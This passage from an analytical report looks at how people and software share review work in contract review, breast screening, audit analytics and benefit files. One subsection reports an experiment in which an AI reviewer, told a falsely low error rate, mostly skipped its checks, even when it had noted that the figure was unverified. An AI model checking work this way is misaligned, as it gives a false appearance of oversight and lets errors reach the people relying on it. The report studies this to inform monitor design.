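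Nielsen's experiment planted nothing, so it measured neither m nor u, and its finding of equal quality is compatible with any row. The experiment shows that highlighting need not make people worse at finding what they already know to look for. An auditor reading contracts for unusual clauses has a task closer to the developers', because the clause that matters may be one nobody thought to list.

### A test that would settle it

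*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. These would show which arrangement finds the most problems, but not why. To find out whether the AI's marks draw people away from unmarked problems, researchers would have to control which problems the AI marks.

Researchers could plant problems in contracts of realistic length and have a current model mark the ones it finds. For each reader, software would then remove some of the correct marks at random, so that each of these problems was marked for some readers and unmarked for others. Another group would read the same contracts with no marks. If readers who saw marks found an unmarked problem less often than the group without marks did, the marks caused the difference, because both groups read the same contract with the same problem. Researchers should keep the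 problems the model missed in the test but count them separately, since they are probably harder than those whose marks the software removed.

Another group would read the contract, record its findings and then see the marks. People often find more on a second reading, whatever prompts it, so a matching group should read twice without marks. All the groups should have the same total time. Otherwise, the group that reads first and checks afterwards might do better only because it worked longer.

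The test would need to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of unmarked problems found, researchers need about 385 attempts in each group. In the code experiment, the developers with ChatGPT's review had about 56 attempts. Sixty lawyers per group, each meeting eight unmarked problems, would supply 480 attempts, which leaves some margin for the similarity among each lawyer's attempts. Some contracts should contain no planted problems, because readers who expect one in every file will search harder than they do at work.

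## Breast screening and rare errors: attention when most cases are normal

The programs in the code-review experiment held an average of four planted problems, so every reviewer had something to find. Most real records have nothing wrong with them, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A filter changes how often its reviewers meet a target, so the effect affects how well any filter works. The evidence comes mostly from images, including a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram.

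### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for target objects in simulated X-ray pictures of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later test of remedies, calls the effect very robust, though it traces some misses to a habit of pressing the "nothing there" key. Breast screening is harder still, because only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to Wolfe's review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

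People searching for rare targets look at fewer objects, answer "nothing there" sooner and want more evidence before they report a target, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains. They therefore find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers suggests, as a rough estimate, that rarity may account for half of the cancers that screening misses.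 However, the six radiologists knew they were in a study and did not have a clinic's workload, and either could have improved their accuracy.

Searchers are also more likely to miss kinds of target that rarely appear. In an airport-scanner game, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found 27% of those 30 items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer whose queue is full of late-payment clauses may therefore still overlook a kind of clause that turns up once a year.

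The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce it, including making people search more slowly, pairing them with a second searcher and adding common targets of another kind. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms.

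### Two prevalences from one filter

A filter raises the prevalence of relevant documents in the flagged queue and lowers it in the unflagged set. In the worked example, 1% of the whole collection is relevant, compared with 17% of the queue and 0.16% of the unflagged set. The laboratory results suggest that reviewers should recognise a larger share of the relevant documents in the queue than they would if they read the whole collection. This is an advantage of filtering in addition to the hours saved.

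The same results imply that anyone who reads the unflagged set, including readers of elusion samples, will do worse than usual. In the worked example, a perfect reader of 1,500 unflagged documents would find nothing relevant 9% of the time, and the party would then report 100% recall. A reader who misses 30% of relevant documents would find nothing 19% of the time.

### Marks in an image

Radiologists miss abnormalities mainly through search errors, in which they never look at the right place, and recognition errors, in which they look at it briefly and move on. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search* cites estimates that 24–36% of missed targets in mammograms lay in areas the radiologist had not searched. Radiologists inspected only about half of an image before deciding that it showed nothing.

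Software marks can narrow the search further. In a 2012 eye-tracking study, Trafton Drew and colleagues had 47 people without medical training look for targets hidden in visual noise. For some of them, software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless items. When the marks showed where a target might be, people detected targets better overall, but they missed the unmarked targets more often than people without marks missed equivalent ones, and they examined less of the image. The code-review experiment had no such comparison. In Drew's second experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was instead of where to look. They did not help, and they caused no significant loss on unmarked targets, although people again searched less of the image.

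Marking every item avoids the problem because the marks then don't show where the target is. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, in *Errors in Visual Search*, asked 20 students to find a letter T among Ls, with 24 letters scattered over a noisy background. Each image appeared twice, once with a yellow square around every letter. The squares reduced misses of the faintest targets and made no clear difference to the others. Eye tracking showed that people's gaze landed closer to the letters with the squares. People had looked at most of the faint targets they still missed, so the squares had mainly prevented search errors, in which people never look at the target. In a second experiment, the squares again reduced misses but slowed people down when the target was easy to see.

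Half of the images in these experiments contained a target, so the results do not show that the method works when targets are rare. But they suggest a design for text in which software outlines every clause or lists every requirement. The assistant for default judgments, which gave an answer for each of seven requirements, came close to this design.

### How the Swedish trial allocated readers

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening.

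In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but readers studied the images before switching on the marks. They could dismiss anything the program flagged.

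The table comes from Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, and covers the women who received a score. The last column uses their assumption that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour.

| AI score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 | Reading time per cancer found |
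|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 | 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 | 33 minutes |

Readers saw one cancer in every 14 examinations in the top group and one in every 5,000 in the lowest. Lång and colleagues wanted readers to know these rates, expecting this to make them slower to dismiss a finding when cancer was likely and slower to raise an alarm when it was not. They used the prevalence effect deliberately and accepted that readers might miss more of the few cancers with low scores.

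Readers found six cancers in the lowest group, but it may have contained more. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives an idea of what they might have missed, by applying a similar ten-point AI score to past Norwegian examinations. The top score went to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of those found between screenings. About 36% of the cancers found between screenings scored 1 to 7. The software often gives a low risk score to cancers that people also miss.

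### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings and detections for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts of cancers found between screenings.

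| | AI-supported | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity is the medical name for end-to-end recall. Here it is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those found at screening and those that appeared between screenings, for example 338 out of 420. The software and radiologists together found a larger share of cancers than two radiologists did, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Reading time probably fell by less than 44%, because the second readings eliminated were mostly of unremarkable images, which take less time than average. The trial did not measure reading time.

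The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret because each group's sensitivity counts only the cancers that came to light in that group. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra ones were probably too slow-growing to cause symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still help, though some might never have caused harm. Most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade form of cancer confined to the milk ducts.

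Readers in the AI group were told to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they did not simply follow the software. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-positive rate in the interim analysis as a sign that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias. But that rate can reveal only commission errors, in which readers wrongly accept a flag. The researchers had to wait for the cancers found between screenings to detect omission errors, such as passing over a cancer because its score is low.

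The trial tested the absence of a second reader, the marks and the visible scores together, so it cannot separate their effects. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*, an outside expert lists as limitations that the trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Only readers with more than two years' experience could work alone. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely on the software more over time.

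### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. It reveals a possible miss without anyone rereading the images, because the evidence comes from outside the screening process. The tumour grows, the woman notices a lump and sees a doctor, and the diagnosis enters a cancer registry. Researchers then link the registry to the records of everyone screened, including those who were sent home.

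Some interval cancers could not have been caught. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, a tumour may have grown quickly after the screening or been invisible on the mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier image. By that estimate, 19 to 28 of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group were missed despite such signs. According to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång's team is now running the AI on the standard group's images and checking which interval cancers were visible in hindsight.

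The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening produced at most 20% more interval cancers, and it met that standard. Interval cancers are so rare that the trial would have needed nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a real fall of 12%.

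Most document work has no equivalent of the interval cancer to reveal what was missed. If a search fails to find an email, the other side in a lawsuit may never learn that it exists. Cancer registries are an exception because hospitals also report cases to them. A contract clause that auditors overlooked may also come to light when a customer invokes it, but perhaps years later, and only if customers have reason to use it.

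### How much checking pays

Reading takes time, so as errors become rarer there comes a point where looking for them costs more than it saves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates where that point lies for someone checking AI drafts. Suppose that a share q of drafts contains an error. If the error is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find. A found error costs R minutes to repair, and one that slips through costs c minutes later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected later cost. The checker should therefore do nothing when q is below a threshold

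q₀ = κ / (c − R)

and otherwise check for κ × ln(q/q₀) minutes. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to undo if it escapes. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The table applies his formulas to five error rates.

| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking per draft | Share of errors missed | Errors let through per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
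| 30% | 17.8 | 3% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 8% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 5 |

The last column barely changes, so a better model makes the work faster but leaves about as many errors in the finished work until the error rate falls below the threshold. The third column shows that even a perfectly rational checker misses a growing share of errors as they become rare, so a rising miss rate in a real team does not prove carelessness. The model of a rational checker leaves out people's tendency to demand more evidence before reporting a rare target that they have already looked at.

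For the unflagged set in the worked example, where 0.16% of documents matter, the same five-minute search is worthwhile only if finding a document that matters is worth more than about 53 hours of review time. Few contract clauses would meet that test, but a decisive email in a large lawsuit might. The same question arises for the low-scoring mammograms, where a life is at stake and reading takes 100 hours per cancer found.

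The calculation depends on knowing the error rate. Lijo calculates that a checker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes a draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the escaped errors are counted. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors.

### An AI reviewer that checked all or nothing

Lijo tested the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft brief gave nine financial figures for three companies, and one of them was wrong in some drafts. The reviewer could look up any line in the companies' statements. Its instructions set the time lost at three minutes per lookup and ten hours per missed error, so checking all nine figures saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

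When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of 120 reviews. At an error rate of 2%, three in four reviews had no lookups. At 5%, 54% of reviews covered every line, and from 10% upwards all of them did. The model had predicted a gradual increase in lookups. Partial checks would have had some value, since in a separate test one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three caught 48%.

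He then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews it looked up nothing, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

This matters for firms that use a second model to check the first, because an optimistic accuracy figure in the instructions could lead the second model to stop checking. The experiment is weak evidence about people, as Lijo acknowledges, because the reviewer had explicit costs in its instructions and did the arithmetic. It also could not test the prevalence effect, because the batch with a 2% error rate happened to contain no wrong drafts and the 5% batch had only one.

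### From images to text

A document, like a mammogram, stays in view until the reader moves on, so readers miss things by stopping too soon or dismissing something too quickly. Both become more likely when targets are rare. It is therefore reasonable to expect a prevalence effect in document review, but none of these experiments used documents, and the size of the effect there is unknown. The tasks also differ, since a lawyer spends minutes on a contract and follows an argument from clause to clause, whereas a laboratory volunteer scans a picture for a few seconds.

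Judgements about relevance may also shift in the opposite direction. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the prevalence effect with a tendency to stretch a category when its clear examples become rare, and studies the role of feedback in both. A category like "reckless disregard" is easier to stretch than the letter T, so a reviewer who has seen no relevant emails all morning might start flagging weak cases.

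The trial's main result also can't be applied directly to documents. A radiologist read every examination, and the software decided whether a second person would read it too, whereas most document filters leave low-scoring records unread. The trial supports using a score to allocate human reading, but it did not test leaving low-scoring cases unread. A firm could copy the trial by having one person skim the low-scoring documents and two people read the high-scoring ones. Radiologists also learn within weeks whether the women they recalled had cancer, while a contract reviewer may never learn whether a flag was right.

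The laboratory remedy, bursts of common targets with feedback, could improve elusion samples. A supervisor could mix in relevant documents that reviewers had already found, perhaps a tenth of the pile, and tell the reader after each batch which ones they had missed. The reader would then expect to find something, and the share of planted documents they found would give an estimate of their recall. False alarms would probably rise, but it is far easier for a second reader to clear those than for a hospital to recall a healthy woman. One weakness, judging by the airport game, is that people adjust to how often they see each kind of target, and the planted documents would all be of kinds that the filter or its reviewers could already find.

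## Company accounts: how auditors follow up flagged transactions

External auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect investors' decisions. They traditionally examined a sample of transactions, plus some that looked large or risky. Many now run software over every sale, contract or journal entry (a record that moves an amount between accounts) and investigate the exceptions it flags.

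The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of companies listed in the US. According to PCAOB (2024), auditors may pick out all revenue transactions that exceed a certain amount, were processed by certain employees, or have a shipping date that does not match the invoice date. Auditors mostly scan revenue, inventory, journal entries, expected credit losses and investments. Generative AI plays a small part so far. According to an overview published by CalCPA, the California accountants' society, US firms use it in public audits mainly for research and drafting.

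### Small error rates on large populations

Suppose a company posts two million journal entries in a year and 40 of them are wrong. A random sample of 60 entries would include one of the 40 about once in 830 audits. Samples can show whether an account as a whole is badly wrong, but they are a poor way to find rare errors. Scanning every entry could find them, but the more often the software flags correct entries, the more work auditors have to do. The table shows three invented settings of one filter, assuming each flagged entry takes 20 minutes to examine.

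| Correct entries flagged | Wrong entries flagged, of 40 | All flagged entries | Precision | Hours to examine them | Hours per wrong entry flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 | 20,038 | 0.2% | 6,679 | 176 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 2,032 | 1.6% | 677 | 21 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 220 | 9.1% | 73 | 4 |

At the first setting, five auditors working full time would need 33 weeks. The last setting fits an audit timetable, and the PCAOB's release says a scan may return "dozens or even hundreds" of items. But the last setting misses half of the wrong entries. The difficulty comes from the size of the population, since a 1% false-alarm rate on 5,000 contracts would produce only about 50 false flags.

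### How teams shorten the list

The PCAOB allows auditors to group flagged items that share a characteristic and investigate them together. In its example, customers' payments differ from their invoices because of exchange-rate changes, which the contracts allow and the company has accounted for correctly. Software could confirm that explanation for every item by recalculating each payment. Other groupings are riskier. If 180 flagged entries come from the same clerk, and an auditor checks 20 at random and finds nothing wrong, as many as 23 of the 180 could still be wrong at a 95% confidence level.

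A team can also tighten its criteria and run the scan again. If it raises the minimum amount from $10,000 to $50,000, the entries in between are no longer flagged, though no one has read them. The new criteria may be better, for instance if the first run flagged thousands of routine payroll entries, but anyone who sees only the last run can't tell what the earlier ones flagged. Two commenters asked the PCAOB how its rules apply when auditors modify an analysis after completing it, but the final text does not address this.

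Asking the company is the quickest way to clear a flag. A finance manager can often explain a late entry in a minute, but may also be the person who made it. Under PCAOB standards, inquiry alone is not enough evidence for a conclusion. In its oversight work, the regulator has still found auditors who broke its standards when evaluating items their software had identified.

### False alarms and scepticism

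Auditing standards call for professional scepticism, meaning a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) gave practising auditors red flags from an analytic tool and varied how often the tool raised false alarms. The auditors were less sceptical when false alarms were more common. Consistently rewarding scepticism increased it, except when false alarms were common and further investigation was unlikely to find a misstatement.

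Some of this response may be sensible. At the first setting in the table, an auditor would work 176 hours for each wrong entry found. By Lijo's reasoning about checking costs, that is worthwhile only if missing an average wrong entry costs more than those hours of work. But a wrong entry may be a minor slip or part of a fraud, and the auditor can't tell which without investigating. The prevalence effect would also make the few real errors among 20,000 flags easier to miss.

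Barr-Pulliam and colleagues recommend calibrating tools to reduce false alarms. A firm that does this only by setting the filter to flag fewer transactions misses more errors.

### Auditors who inherit a test

Auditors often investigate the results of tests that someone else built. *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) examines whether this affects how auditors respond to the results. Practitioners told the researchers that a central team often runs the first scan of a full population and passes the anomalies to the auditors on the engagement. The *Journal of Accounting Research* published the study in September 2025.

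In the study, 173 auditors from four firms in the Netherlands, with an average of 4.5 years' experience, each judged whether a fictional manufacturer's reported sales were reasonable. Earlier sales, budgets, industry growth and related accounts all fitted the reported rise in sales. But measures such as the number of employees and customers had fallen sharply, a pattern that earlier research had found in companies that committed fraud. The researchers also told participants that the work was about to go over budget and that a filing deadline was near.

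The researchers divided the auditors at random:

- One group helped to develop a set of charts. They wrote down what data they would use and where they would get it, read that they had spent many hours on the work, and made one chart that showed no warning sign.
- A second group learned that a teammate called Sam had developed the charts.
- A third group also inherited Sam's charts, with a memo about the hours Sam had spent on finding, checking and charting the data.
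- The last group had no charts and worked from the figures.

The first three groups then saw the same five charts, one of which showed the fall. Everyone had access to the same data.

| | Developed the charts (35 auditors) | Inherited them (34) | Inherited them with a memo (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted more testing of any kind | 54% | 26% | 34% |
| Acted on the warning sign itself | 37% | 21% | 47% |

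Auditors counted as acting on the warning sign if they tested it further, asked the company's management about it or told the audit manager. In the first row, inheriting the charts had a clear effect, though with groups this small the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 50 percentage points. In the second row, chance could explain the difference between the first two groups. The memo had a clear effect in the second row but not in the first.

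NC State's press release, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, merges two measures. It reports that 54% of auditors who developed the test wanted more work and went to their manager or the company, but in the 2023 draft, 54% is only the share who wanted more testing.

Of the auditors without charts, 53% acted on the warning sign, compared with 21% of those who inherited the charts without a memo. The auditors without charts had to work through the raw data and took 42% longer than the group that developed the charts.

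### Why inheriting might matter

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. They argue that people who feel a test is theirs also feel responsible for following up on its results. Auditors who had helped develop the charts rated their sense of ownership at 4.7 out of 10, against 3.6 for those who had inherited them. In a statistical analysis, ownership accounted for part of the difference in requests for more testing.

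Two other explanations fit the data less well. Distrust does not explain why the auditors who had inherited the charts acted less, because the groups were equally confident that the charts were reliable. It is also not clear that they overlooked the warning sign. When the researchers asked afterwards about inconsistencies in the data, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned it. This suggests that some auditors saw the problem but did not act on it, although a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference in noticing.

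The ownership explanation has weak points too. The difference in ratings was borderline. In the 2023 draft, the memo's effect on follow-up through ownership was not significant, though the published abstract attributes the results as a whole to ownership. The memo worked only for the half of auditors who scored as more empathetic on a questionnaire, perhaps because they could imagine Sam's effort. Splitting a small sample this way often produces chance findings, so the memo needs a larger test.

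If ownership is the cause, it took little to create, since these auditors made only one chart and did not use it. A firm with a central analytics team could let each audit team set some of the criteria and record its reasons, much as Snowflake's auditors write the rules for their contract agent. That would take more effort than a memo, but it might be better at getting auditors to do more testing.

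The participants said they inherited 38% of the analytics they used. Inheriting reduced requests for testing only among those with more experience of data charts. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem could grow as auditors use these tools more.

### Sharing work with a colleague or a tool

Sam was a colleague, so the experiment does not show how auditors treat exceptions from software. Pearson (2025), in *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance*, compared working with a colleague and working with technology, using accounting students as stand-ins for inexperienced auditors. Some divided a task with a colleague, some divided it with a technological tool, and some did it alone. Those who shared it with a colleague did significantly worse than either of the other groups. They were also less engaged, and Pearson attributes their weaker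 performance to this lower engagement.

This is mildly encouraging for document filters. People may slacken because they assume a colleague will cover for them, and may not assume the same of a tool. But a flagged list from a central analytics team comes from both colleagues and a tool, and auditors might see it as the work of either. Students doing a short task also have not used a tool that has been right for months, which is when people may begin to rely on it.

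In *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic review a 2011 experiment in which novices who explored on their own found more weaknesses in a company's controls than those who relied on a system. They also point out that an AI model may list outliers without explaining why they stand out or what auditors should look for. An auditor with such a list has even less information to work with than one with Sam's charts.

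Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, most of them partners and managers at large audit firms. Firms generally made AI tools optional, although managers had to explain why they had not used one. The interviewees saw this policy, along with training, as a way to keep auditors from losing skills. The interviews can't show how carefully auditors work with the tools, because they describe policies, which partners have an interest in presenting well.

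Handing work to AI might also affect how well auditors do their next task. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test this. In the first, junior auditors would either work on an allowance for loan losses themselves or prompt an AI to do it, then take a reasoning test and answer questions about their motivation. In the second, more senior auditors would also do the allowance work themselves or with AI. Some would then rank a list of reasons to find their work rewarding, before all of them made a judgement on a separate audit task. Holmstrom and Peters predict that AI will lower motivation, and with it the quality of later judgements, and that the ranking exercise will limit these effects. The proposal has no results yet. If the prediction is right, a filter could weaken auditors' follow-up even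 when its flags are accurate.

### Auditors who discount good advice

Auditors also reject AI output they should use. Holmstrom and Peters cite research in which auditors gave less weight to evidence contradicting a client when it came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It would help the client, because an auditor who doubts the source of a flag has an easy reason to accept management's explanation.

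*Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes two experiments in which Mark Peecher and colleagues tested one possible reason auditors discount AI-supported advice. The researchers' theory is that auditors who feel weak at AI see their firm's enthusiasm for it as a threat and defend themselves by discounting its output. Before working on an audit case, some of the participants, who were experienced auditors in the Netherlands, wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. In the second experiment, a third group wrote about their commute. Those who wrote about a weakness were more likely to discount good AI-supported advice severely, and those who wrote about their strengths used more of it. Peecher (2026) recommends that firms tell experienced auditors that AI extends their judgement and does not replace it.

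The advice in these experiments was good, so more reliance was an improvement. Firms also need to know whether the same exercise makes auditors accept bad advice. Li and colleagues' case could not show whether auditors follow up too much, because its warning sign was real and more follow-up was always better. A stronger experiment would give auditors a mix of real and false flags and count how many of each they pursued. An intervention that raised only the number of real flags pursued would help auditors tell the two apart, while one that raised both counts equally would only create more work.

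### What US rules require

The PCAOB amended two standards in 2024 to cover what it calls technology-assisted analysis. According to its page on the amendments, the changes apply to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so for many companies the audit of the 2026 calendar year will be the first affected.

Under paragraph 49 of the PCAOB's standard on auditors' responses to risk, auditors who identify items for investigation in a test of details, which examines items within an account, should determine whether these items, singly or together, indicate a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls. Auditors decide what type of work to do and how much. Several commenters had asked whether auditors must test every flagged item or may test a sample, and the PCAOB declined to prescribe either.

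Under paragraph 50, auditors who select specific items, such as flagged transactions, must decide whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that the remaining items include a material misstatement. If there is, they must carry out tests that address the risk. The PCAOB says this restates an existing duty. The paragraph sets no sample size or maximum error rate, so an auditor might reach the decision without opening any of the remaining items.

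It is also unclear when paragraph 50 applies. PCAOB standards distinguish between testing all items, testing specific items and sampling. A firm could argue that software which scans every entry has tested all of them, leaving no remaining items to consider. Commenters asked a related question: if software compares every invoice with a shipment and finds no mismatches, is that enough evidence? The PCAOB replied that it depends on the facts, and that auditors may also need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as purchase orders and cash receipts. Since June 2026, firms have been able to put questions like these to PCAOB staff and receive informal views (PCAOB, 2026).

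Outside documents matter because a scan covers only the records the company supplies, so it can't flag a transaction that the company kept out of its ledger. Auditors must therefore test whether the company's information is accurate and complete, or test the controls over it. A new paragraph in the PCAOB's auditing standards adds checks on electronic records that the company received from outside and passed to the auditor, including whether the company altered them. PCAOB (2025) announced guidance with examples of how to apply the paragraph.

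Auditors can measure the unflagged set in money instead of entries, which better suits the question in paragraph 50. Suppose the unflagged entries total $500 million and an overstatement of $5 million would be material. The auditor draws 300 individual dollars at random and examines the entry to which each belongs, so larger entries are more likely to be selected. If none of these entries is overstated, the auditor can be 95% confident that the total overstatement is below 1%, or $5 million. At 20 minutes an entry, this takes at most 100 hours. The method works poorly for understated entries and can't find missing ones.

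### Paperwork for flags

In recent reports, according to CalCPA, inspectors criticised firms for using AI to detect unusual journal entries without documenting how they had calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they had evaluated false alarms. This counts as a deficiency even if the AI's output was right. The amended standards do not deal specifically with AI or with how firms govern their tools. A separate PCAOB standard on firms' quality control covers technological resources and takes effect on 15 December 2026. *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026) reports on the regulator's answers to firms' questions about that standard.

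The American Institute of CPAs, which issues guidance for audits of private companies, published a practice aid on AI in October 2026. It advises auditors to establish early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, and warns that AI can distort evidence and judgement unless firms strengthen supervision and scepticism (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). CalCPA's overview, which draws on the institute's standards, says that an AI-generated exception report is not sufficient evidence by itself and that noting "AI tool was used" is not adequate documentation.

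These demands could discourage firms from scanning everything. CalCPA recounts a PCAOB board member's warning that inspectors might "turn over every rock" in a model's documentation and make AI harder to defend than manual sampling. A filter that flags more entries also creates more false alarms to document, while entries it doesn't flag need no explanation. A firm could cut its paperwork by choosing the last setting in the table of journal entries, but that setting misses 20 of the 40 errors. Inspectors could reduce that temptation by asking for the evidence behind the firm's paragraph 50 decision as well as its records of the flags.

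## Benefit files and court claims: checking what was not flagged

Public offices also hold more files than their staff can read closely. Two US proposals would have AI read every file and point staff to possible errors. The evidence for the first, on food assistance, comes from a simulation. A Stanford team has tested the second, on debt lawsuits, with law students and real court filings. In both, much depends on what happens to the files the AI does not flag.

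### Payment errors and the 6% target

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 36 million Americans buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much they get, and until now the federal government has paid the full cost of the benefits. A state's payment error rate is its overpayments plus its underpayments, divided by the total benefits it issues. A state that overpays $7 million and underpays $3 million on $100 million of benefits has a rate of 10%. Most errors are unintentional, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

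A 2025 law makes most states pay part of their SNAP benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or higher. The state's share is 5% for rates from 6% to just under 8% (Brookings, *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25*, 2026) and can be as high as 15%. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, according to USDA (2026), the federal department that runs the programme. Only nine states and the US Virgin Islands are below 6% (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2026).

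States are due to start paying on 1 October 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026). Higham's *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (2026) reports that congressional negotiators unveiled a bill on 6 December 2026 that would postpone this to fiscal 2030. Congress has not yet passed it.

To bring their rates down, some states have an experienced worker check cases before the money goes out. These workers can't check every detail of every case, so they have to choose what to look at.

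### What the simulation assumes

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, compares ways of choosing. No AI read any case file for this study. It starts from federal audit records, which list the errors that auditors found in a sample of households and the cause of each. The cause determines whether AI could have detected the error. A model can compare a mistyped wage with the pay stub in the file, but a job that nobody reported leaves nothing to compare. A random draw then decides which of the detectable errors receive a flag. The main assumptions are:

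- The AI flags 80% of detectable errors.
- 80% of its flags point to a real error.
- Reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors flagged.
- An ordinary check, made without a flag, covers one category of the case, such as earned income. It takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting every error in that category.

Reviewers can use the flags alone, or ignore them and make ordinary checks, starting with the households that a statistical model rates most likely to contain an error. In the combined design, they work through all the flags without searching those cases further, then make ordinary checks on the unflagged cases, highest risk first.

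### One household

A household's monthly benefit might be too high because of two errors. A caseworker mistyped the wages, which adds $100. The household also didn't report regular money from a relative, which adds another $150. The file contains the pay stub but nothing about the relative.

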